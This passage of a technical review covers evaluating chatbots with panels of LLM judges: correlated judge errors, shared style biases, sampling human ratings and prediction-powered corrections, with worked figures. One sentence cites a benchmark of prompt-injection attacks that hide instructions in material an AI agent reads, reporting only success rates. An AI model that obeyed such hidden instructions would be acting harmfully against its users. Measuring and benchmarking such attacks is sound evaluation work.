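If all 32 judges answer "implies", the panel's split is 100/0/0, and its squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. Since 0.54 / 0.26 is about 2.1, the panel is about as accurate as a sample of two people on this item, even though every judge chose the most common label. This measure suits predicting how much people will disagree, but it is too strict for a benchmark that needs one verdict per item.

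The variety measure captures how much the judges' deviations differ from one another, but not how large they are. A poor judge with unusual errors can therefore increase variety while moving the panel further from human opinion. On MNLI, Li and colleagues found that among panels of the same size, the more varied ones were nearly always closer to the human split (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98). On AlphaNLI, the relationship was much weaker, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.42.

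Adding more judges would barely help. If further models resembled the 32 already tested, an unlimited number of them would raise the closeness results only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66 people.

Choosing different judges helped more. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven models that were most accurate individually and tried replacing one or two of them. They ran eight tests, using the three inference datasets and 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. From the panels that were more accurate than the original, they picked the most varied one. This raised variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

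The removed models ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The strongest models shared so many errors that a weaker model with different errors was more useful.

The accuracy gains are fragile, though. On 1,000 items, 0.1 points is a single item, and the researchers searched 3,645 panels of five and 6,475 panels of seven on the same items they used to report the results. The gains in variety are much larger and less likely to come from the search alone.

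Accuracy must also rise because a diversity score can mostly reflect how often models are wrong. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) examined a simple score, the share of questions that two models don't both answer correctly. Across groups of three models, it had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the models' average error rate, so choosing a panel by this score alone would mostly select weak models.

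### Better than the average judge, worse than the best

A panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one, so these findings need not contradict the experiment by Verga and colleagues, in which a panel of three small judges outperformed GPT-4 on most tests. In Kohli's study, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI. The panel scored 4.5 points higher, about level with the best judge. On the other three datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

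For a panel of three, the difference from the best judge is easy to calculate when every vote is either right or wrong:

panel accuracy − best judge's accuracy = P(only the best is wrong) − P(only the best is right).

When the two weaker judges outvote the best one, the panel gains if they are right and loses if they are wrong. Kim measured both outcomes on three sets of questions, using every trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Losses were 2.7 to 3.9 times as common as gains, and the majority beat the best member in 10%, 5% and 0.6% of trios on the three sets.

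A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its best judge. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36. The panel provided only about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge.

In the same study, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family added more than giving an existing judge a new prompt. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05 between same-family and different-family pairs, which suggests an owner can't assume how much a new family will add.

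Comparing a panel with its best member also assumes that someone knows which member is best. That requires human labels or an answer key, and the best member can change with the task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate judge on MNLI, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on SNLI and RewardBench. When Kim picked the best model using half the questions and compared it with the panel on the other half, the panel won more often, in 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

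Identifying the best judge takes a fair number of labels. If two judges are each right about 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 10 percentage points with 100 labelled items and about 3 with 1,000. A benchmark owner with no labels is therefore better off using a panel than picking a judge at random. With several hundred labels, the owner can test whether one judge does better and use the same labels to correct the scores.

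### Subtracting a shared influence

Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from a panel that provides about two. The results support this for the methods tested, but it isn't true of every possible panel. Suppose judges A and B both respond to an answer's style, s, with different strengths:

A = quality + 0.4s
B = quality + 0.8s

If judge A's score equals quality plus a style bias, and judge B's score equals quality plus twice that bias, their errors are perfectly correlated and the formula gives one effective vote. But 2A − B equals quality, so combining the scores this way removes the effect of style. This works only if someone knows how strongly each judge responds to style and the strengths differ. It also amplifies random error. If the judges also have independent random errors with equal variance, the error of 2A − B has five times that variance.

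CARE, the confounder-aware method from the previous section, is meant to estimate shared influences from the judges' scores alone. Zhao and colleagues report that it had up to 26.8% less error than majority voting. That largest reduction was on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, where CARE had only about 9% less error than a simple mean of the scores. Across six datasets with numerical ratings, it had on average 17% less error than the simple mean and 13% less than majority voting.

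CARE has two versions, and choosing between them can matter more than deciding whether to use CARE at all. On SHP, a set of human preferences, a majority vote was right 62.6% of the time. One version of CARE raised this to 69.5%, and the other lowered it to 54.3%. An owner would need some labelled answers to tell which version to use.

Zhao and colleagues also tested answers with no content. When an answer consisted only of "Thought process:", a majority of the judges marked it correct 67% of the time, and CARE reduced this to zero. For "Solution", CARE reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%.

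Kohli didn't test CARE but expects it and similar methods to face the same limit as other weighting schemes, because judges' errors are nearly as correlated between model families as within them. Zhao and colleagues used small judges (at most 14 billion parameters), so their results may not carry over to the stronger models in Kohli's panel.

### When every judge agrees on an error

Some evaluation systems send an item for further checking only if the judges disagree. These systems can't catch an error that all the judges make. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) developed a test for this problem and a way to handle panels that fail it.

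In one test, three small open-weight judges accepted or rejected factual claims without looking anything up. The false claims were true ones with a number or a name changed. The correlation between the judges' missed errors was 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. Among the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with a wrong number, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For wrong names, they accepted 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate.

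JuryProbe first tests the panel on claims already known to be true or false. It classifies the panel as risky if the correlation between the judges' missed errors is above 0.15, the judges unanimously accept false claims more than 1.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, and this excess is statistically significant. From then on, the same judges recheck any claim that a majority accepts, using a trusted reference text, while claims that the majority rejects stay rejected.

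| Procedure | False claims accepted (wrong number) | True claims accepted (wrong number) | False claims accepted (wrong name) | True claims accepted (wrong name) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote without references | 42.7% | 58.1% | 11.9% | 63.9% |
| Check only disagreements | 20.1% | 76.2% | 3.5% | 84.1% |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 0% | 63.9% |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

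The improvement comes from the reference texts. Whenever JuryProbe classified the panel as risky, it did exactly what a simple rule of checking all accepted claims would do. The initial test only determines whether that checking is worth doing. JuryProbe needed 50% to 62% fewer judge calls with references than it would take to check every claim, but it never recovered the roughly 40% of true claims that the judges had wrongly rejected.

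These are best-case results, because the references were reliable and directly relevant. On scientific claims, Zhou and Lin also tried a basic search program that often failed to find the right evidence. With this program, acceptance of false claims still fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from 60% to about 30%. The initial test also needs repeating with new labelled claims when the kinds of error change.

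Judges also share errors when they score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared three LLM judges with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch expected such different designs to produce different errors.

The sample consisted of the 12 verdicts on which Jev was most confident but wrong from each of seven datasets with graded scores, 84 in total. The three LLM judges gave the same wrong score in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, another model of the same type as Jev, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Taking the median score across judges was never significantly better than using the most accurate single judge.

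The human labels may explain part of this. Where several people had scored the same item, they disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out. On essays by English learners, 36.3% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the three LLM judges. If missing instructions are the cause, adding them might help more than adding judges, but Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this.

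### Shared errors and shared style preferences

The main datasets used by Kohli and by Li and colleagues test language inference on short plain texts, with no competing answers that differ in layout or tone. The results therefore show that LLM judges share errors, but not whether they share a style bias. RewardBench is closer to a chatbot benchmark, but Kohli did not separate the errors there by length or formatting.

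A high number of effective votes can hide a style bias that the judges share. For example, nine judges might make independent errors when two answers have the same formatting, but always choose the markdown answer when only one of the two uses markdown. If both answers in every test pair have the same formatting, φ is 0 and the panel appears to provide nine votes. If every pair contains exactly one markdown answer, and that answer is better half the time, all nine judges are wrong on the same half of the pairs, so φ is 1 and the panel provides one vote.

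A preference for markdown that the human labellers share won't appear in φ either, because verdicts that follow it may count as correct.

A benchmark's owner should therefore measure φ on the kinds of answers the benchmark compares, including pairs in which the better answer has plainer formatting. The owner can adapt JuryProbe's comparison with independence to these pairs. If three judges each choose the worse, more heavily formatted answer 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will do so in 2.7% of pairs. A rate of 15% would mean the judges share a weakness. The owner could then remove the formatting from both answers and ask the judges again to see how many shared errors disappear.

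## Checking judge scores with a sample of human ratings

If every judge on a panel prefers markdown, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the bias, and a regression can only remove the effects of styles that someone thought to measure. Human ratings avoid both problems. A benchmark's owner can have people rate a few hundred of the answers, measure how much the judge's scores differ from theirs, and subtract the difference without knowing what caused it. This works only if the right people rate a properly drawn sample.

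### Who rates, and what they see

The raters should fit the standard the benchmark's owner chose, such as users if the benchmark is meant to predict users' choices, or lawyers if it is meant to rank legal advice. The choice of raters can matter more than the quality of the judge, since the scores from Narayanan's judge agreed fairly well with experts' ratings but hardly at all with crowdworkers' ratings.

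Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge rated it, because either could sway them. The annotators in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), a study of how closely models stick to the data they are given, saw neither. Raters should also see the two answers in random order and be allowed to declare a tie if the judge can.

The owner also has to decide whether raters see the formatting. If layout is part of the standard, raters should see the answers as users would, with headings and bullet points rendered. If it isn't, the owner should strip the formatting for the raters, since people also tend to vote for formatted answers. The judge should still read the answers in the form the benchmark uses, because its verdicts on that form are the ones being checked. An owner who is unsure can show each version to half the raters and see how much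 the formatting changes their choices.

Ratings used to improve a judge's prompt can't also be used to check the judge. In the study of faithfulness, the researchers adjusted a prompt until DeepSeek's verdicts fitted 540 human labels better. Its agreement with people (weighted Cohen's kappa) was 0.555 on those labels and 0.350 on 108 new ones. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.71 on both sets, so agreement doesn't always drop, but testing on new labels is the only way to find out whether it does.

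### Sampling easy pairs as well as hard ones

The owner should draw the rated pairs at random within groups, such as each combination of model and type of task. Random selection makes the judge's errors in the sample representative of its errors in the whole benchmark, and grouping ensures that no model or task gets only a few ratings. Choosing pairs because they are short or easy to rate would make the sample unrepresentative.

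It can make sense to sample more heavily from pairs with large differences in style and pairs on which the judges disagree. A judge is more likely to be wrong about these pairs, so each human rating tends to reveal more. If two answers are formatted alike and all the judges agree, a human rating will usually confirm the verdict.

Suppose a panel overstates a model's win rate and the owner wants to know by how much. To find out, the owner still has to rate some of the unanimous pairs and then reweight the results.

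| Panel's verdict | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs rated by people | Overstatement among rated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 8,000 | 200 | 5 points |
| Split | 2,000 | 200 | 20 points |

Each rated unanimous pair represents 40 pairs in the benchmark, and each rated split pair represents 10. With those weights, the overstatement is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points. A plain average of the 400 ratings would give 12.5 points, because split pairs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the benchmark. If the owner had assumed that unanimous verdicts were right and rated only split pairs, the estimate would have been 4 points, because it would have left out the errors that all the judges share. The previous section showed that panels make such errors.

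*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, used a sample of this kind. People rated 119 cases drawn at random and another 100 on which a committee of judges had disagreed. GPT-4o mini judged the attack successful in 23.7% of these cases, and the human raters in 27.9%. According to the paper, these figures don't carry over directly to the whole benchmark, because the sample has a larger share of disputed cases than the benchmark does.

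To reweight the ratings, the owner only needs to record each pair's probability of being sampled, which must be above zero, and weight its ratings by the inverse of that probability. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Jane Paik Kim (2026) calculated that unequal sampling reduced the number of ratings needed by up to 12.9% when the judge predicted human ratings very well in one group and hardly at all in the other. With a moderate difference between the groups, the reduction was just over 2%. For most benchmarks, then, the better reason to oversample pairs with large style differences is to learn how the judge handles them.

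### Whether a judge can stand in for a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a way to decide whether a judge can replace human raters. At least three people and the judge label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items. The test then checks whether the judge represents the group about as well as one of its members does.

This method compares the judge with one annotator at a time, say Anna. For each item, it counts how many of the other annotators chose the same label as Anna and how many chose the same label as the judge. Whichever of the two matches more annotators gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Because human labels cost more, the judge can score somewhat lower than Anna and still win. The allowance is 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowdworkers. A significance test checks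 that the judge's shortfall is smaller than the allowance. After the comparison is repeated for each annotator and corrected for the number of tests, the judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

Suppose Anna does better than the judge on 20 of 100 items, the judge does better on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so Anna has 85 points and the judge has 80. The judge's shortfall of 5 percentage points has a standard error of about 6. It is 2.5 standard errors below the allowance of 20 points, so the judge counts as beating Anna. With the same proportions on only 30 items, the result would not be significant.

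Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On MT-Bench and SummEval, which come up often in work on LLM judges, none of the models passed with a plain prompt. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval when the prompt included four labelled examples, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any method they tried. This may be partly because each MT-Bench item had only about two human labels, so leaving out one annotator usually left a single person to compare with.

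A judge that passes the test can still distort a ranking. One annotator's bias affects only the items that person labels, and another annotator may have the opposite bias, but a judge applies the same bias to all 10,000 comparisons. Because of the allowance, a judge can also pass despite being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Passing is a reason to use the judge, but its win rates still need correcting.

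### Prediction-powered inference

The owner wants to know the average human score over all the items but has human scores for only some of them. For any set of items,

average human score = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score).

The judge has scored everything, so the first term on the right is known. The owner can estimate the second from the rated sample, which gives

corrected score = judge's average over all items + average human-minus-judge difference on the rated sample.

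Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's win rate on the whole benchmark and adds a correction, which is the human win rate minus the judge's win rate on a sample rated by both. If the sample is random, the result is right on average however biased the judge is. A judge that adds 10 points to every win rate raises the benchmark win rate by 10 and lowers the correction by 10, so the bias cancels whether it comes from markdown, a cheerful tone or a cause nobody has identified.

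Suppose a judge gives a model a 60% win rate on 10,000 comparisons, and people then rate a random 400 of them:

| | People: win | People: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: win | 176 | 68 | 244 |
| Judge: loss | 32 | 124 | 156 |
| Total | 208 | 192 | 400 |

On these 400 comparisons, the model's win rate is 61% according to the judge and 52% according to people. The average human-minus-judge difference is (32 − 68) / 400, or −9 points, so the corrected win rate is 60 − 9 = 51%.

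To find the standard error, note that the difference is 0 when the judge and the rater agree and +1 or −1 when they don't. They disagreed on a quarter of the items, so the variance of the difference is 0.25 − 0.09² = 0.242. Adding the small uncertainty in the judge's own average gives

standard error = √(0.242 / 400 + 0.24 / 10,000) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

The judge's 60% is about 9 points too high, but its standard error is only half a point, so on its own it would have looked much more precise.

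But the owner could have got the same precision by ignoring the judge. The 400 human ratings alone give 52%, with a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 400), which is also 2.5 points. The judge disagrees with people so often that the differences between its scores and theirs vary almost as much as the human ratings.

### Giving the judge less weight

The judge's scores become useful once they count for less. The correction can also be written as

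corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average on the sample).

With λ = 1, this is the same calculation as before, 52 + (60 − 61) = 51. With λ = 0, it uses only the human ratings. The judge scored the sample 1 point higher than the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly favourable to the model. The human average should therefore come down a little, but by less than a full point, because the judge does not reliably predict human ratings.

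The weight that gives the smallest variance is

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / [variance of judge scores × (1 + n/N)],

where n is the number of rated items and N the number that only the judge scored. The covariance is 176/400 − 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.123, and the judge's variance is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.238. With N at roughly 10,000, λ is 0.50. The corrected win rate becomes 51.5% and its standard error falls to 2.2 points. The variance is about a quarter lower, as if the owner had collected 530 human ratings instead of 400.

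When there are many more judge scores than human ratings, the variance falls by a fraction approximately equal to the squared correlation between the two, which is 0.25 here. A judge with a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the variance by about 80%, and a judge with no correlation would leave it unchanged.

An owner can sometimes raise the correlation by predicting the human rating from more than the judge's verdict. Kim's version of the method allows this, so the prediction could include differences in length and formatting. The human ratings then determine whether a long answer should lose credit. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing a judge's preference for length helps only if the standard it is compared with doesn't share that preference. On one set of answers whose reference ranking also rewarded detail, the share of the two best answers that the judge found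 fell from 0.58 to 0.52 after the correction. The owner should fit the prediction model on separate ratings, because a flexible model may otherwise overfit the sample and make the judge look better than it is.

### High agreement is not enough

Researchers often report that their judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a constructed example to show how this can go wrong. A developer asks a chatbot to write more plainly, which improves its answers by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also makes them shorter. The judge favours longer answers, so the lost length lowers its scores by almost exactly the same amount.

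The judge's raw scores showed no improvement (−0.08 points), although the judge's agreement with human ratings was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. After people rated 15 answers of each kind, prediction-powered inference estimated the improvement at 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The agreement was high because both the judge and the people could tell good answers from bad ones, but it provided little information about the much smaller difference the developer wanted to measure.

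In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge with little random error but a steady bias produces narrow intervals around the wrong number.

### One correction per model

The judge's error depends on how a model writes, so the owner can't measure it once and subtract it from every score. Suppose model A uses a lot of markdown and model B writes plain prose:

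| | Judge's win rate | Judge's overstatement | Corrected separately | Corrected by the average (5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 9 points | 51% | 55% |
| Model B | 55% | 1 point | 54% | 50% |

Model B is better, but subtracting the same number from both models' scores cannot change their order. A sample that mixes the two models' answers would therefore estimate the average error correctly but leave the style bias in the ranking.

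*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a severe case of this with real answers. Mistral Large judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. The correct answers were known, so Fiedler could compare each estimate of the accuracy gap between the two models with the true gap. One method used one model's answers to estimate how often the judge recognises right and wrong answers, then applied those rates to both models.

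| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error rates shared between models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error rates estimated for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction was worse than no correction. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones but did considerably better with Qwen's. The method divides by a measure of how well the judge separates right from wrong, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the models. Estimating error rates separately for each model removed the confident but wrong result, but left an interval more than 100 points wide.

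Prediction-powered inference was the only method to get the sign right in biology, but it overstated the lead, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points just missed the true value. The method is right on average, but an unlucky sample can still give a wrong estimate, and a judge this poor does little to reduce the error. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims where those rates are high or differ a lot between models. The study didn't look at style, but a judge swayed by formatting would cause the same problem whenever the models format differently.

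Correcting each model's scores separately takes many human ratings. At 400 per model, a leaderboard of 20 models needs 8,000. Using the same prompts for every model can reduce this number, because a hard prompt then tends to lower all the scores together and has less effect on the gaps between them. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) tested this on six sets of machine translations and found that comparing systems on the same texts was generally more efficient.

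They also show that the correlation that matters for comparing two models is the one, across prompts, between the difference in the models' human scores and the difference in their judge scores. The square of this correlation is approximately the fraction by which using the judge reduces the number of human ratings needed, so a squared correlation of 0.4 means about 40% fewer ratings. Because the correlation is squared, even a judge that reliably prefers the answers people dislike can be useful if its scores are given a negative weight.

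### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its own task, using the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. Neither better statistical methods nor an unlimited number of judge scores can overcome this limit.

The theorem covers scores with two values, such as right or wrong, and any method that is correct on average. It assumes that the owner draws the human-labelled items at random from the whole set and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the prompt. Here, "no better" means that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half of the time, but no more often than the model earns a positive label.

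A hypothetical example shows why such a judge saves so few human labels. A model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. The judge spots all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 correct ones, so it agrees with the human labels 90% of the time. Someone who marked every answer as correct without reading it would agree just as often. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is 0.44, so the judge saves 44% of the labels. The theorem limits this saving to 50% for any judge that meets the condition.

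Agreement can be even more misleading. If human raters approve 90% of the answers and a judge approves a random 90%, the judge will agree with the human labels 82% of the time and its average will be exactly right. But the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed, because confirming its average would take as many labels as estimating the average without it.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most human labeling that a judge could save on real benchmarks. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, combining its scores with the human labels was at best as good as having nearly twice as many labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the gain was often much smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped a little.

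For win rates, the condition compares the judge's agreement with the model's share of wins, so it applies mainly to models that win most of their comparisons. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo won about 76% of 5,360 human comparisons, while the LLM judge agreed with people 68% of the time. If that agreement rate holds for this model's comparisons, using the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

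The theorem doesn't apply to the worked example, because the judge's 75% agreement with people is higher than the model's 52% win rate. A judge could then reduce the number of human ratings needed by more than half, but it would have to agree with people about 85% of the time. The judge in the example reduces the number by only a quarter.

The limit also loosens when judging is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference solution. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum rises from two to four. Open-ended requests usually have no reference solution.

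### How many ratings to collect

Kim turns these results into a formula for planning. Let n* be the number of human ratings the owner would need without a judge, N the number of items the judge scores, and R² the squared correlation between the judge's predictions and the human ratings. Solving Kim's equation for the number of human ratings gives

ratings needed = n* × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N).

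An owner who would otherwise need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if the judge scores 2,000 items with an R² of 0.70. This is optimistic because it requires a correlation of 0.84 between judge scores and human ratings. With the judge from the worked example, the owner would still need about 300 ratings to match the precision of 400. The owner also needs a pilot study to estimate R², and will collect too few ratings if the pilot overestimates it.

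Even a well-planned sample of human ratings can't reliably separate the closest models on a leaderboard. Near the top of AlpacaEval, half of the neighbouring models were about 1 point apart or less. Measuring one win rate near 50% to within 1 point takes about 9,600 human ratings, or about 7,200 if judge scores are unlimited and explain 25% of the variance in human ratings (an R² of 0.25). For most benchmarks, it's more realistic to use human ratings to check large differences and report close neighbours as tied.

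Very small samples cause a different problem, because the owner has to estimate the judge's error, its weight and the uncertainty from the same few ratings. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or other condition, and software released with the study does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. The recommended minimum makes the interval trustworthy but still leaves it wide, because a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 9 points with 30 ratings and without the judge's scores.

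Arawjo also suggests using the squared correlation between judge scores and human ratings to decide whether to use a judge. In the simulations, at a value of 0.4, adding the judge's scores made the human ratings about as informative as 1.5 times as many ratings alone. Below 0.2, a benchmark owner might as well use only the human ratings.

### Modelling the judge's mistakes

Prediction-powered inference doesn't care what kind of mistakes a judge makes. Other methods estimate the error rates directly, which is useful when a benchmark has to decide whether a model meets a fixed standard. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They use a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge flags real failures and how often it flags good answers by mistake, then adjust the limit to match:

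limit for the judge = false alarm rate + (detection rate − false alarm rate) × true limit.

Suppose the limit on a model's true failure rate is 25%. A judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers would report a failure rate of 30% for a model exactly at the limit. To be 95% sure that the model is below the limit, the owner must subtract a safety margin from that 30%. With 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, and 10,000 judge scores, the formula gives a margin of about 5 points, nearly all of it due to uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The model therefore passes if the judge reports a failure rate below about 25%.

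| Method | True failure rate at which a model has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 18% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers | 19% |
| With a judge that flags 70% of failures and 30% of good answers | 6% |

The better judge makes the test slightly less strict than human labels alone, while the weaker one makes it nearly impossible for a decent model to pass. Feng and colleagues derive exactly how good a judge must be to help. Their test detects good models less often than prediction-powered methods do, which they accept because the owner can learn from it what kind of errors the judge makes.

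With few labels, the estimated error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts them to a range that is consistent with the human labels. This can introduce some bias, but it makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample. The restriction lowered the average squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when combined with grouping items by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest with the fewest labels. A benchmark owner who publishes rankings may still prefer a method without the added bias, since competitors will ask about its direction.

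### Stopping early

An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the owner fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the results once. If the owner checks after each batch of ratings and stops as soon as one model looks clearly ahead, each extra check is another chance to mistake a random lead for a real one.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops confidence intervals that stay valid however often the owner checks the results. As ratings come in, the method learns where human opinion is hard to predict and sends more of those items to people. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and the method reweights the ratings to account for the unequal chances. On data from Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 points wide, 21% fewer than the best competing method,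 which needed about 1,100.

But the competing method also allowed for repeated looks at the data. An owner who fixes the sample size in advance and looks once needs at most about 385 human ratings for a 95% interval of that width, even without a judge. Being able to stop at any time therefore more than doubles the number of ratings needed in this case. The extra ratings may be worth collecting on a site where votes arrive every day and people watch the ranking change, but an owner who commissions ratings for a single release will usually do better to fix the number in advance and wait until they are all in.
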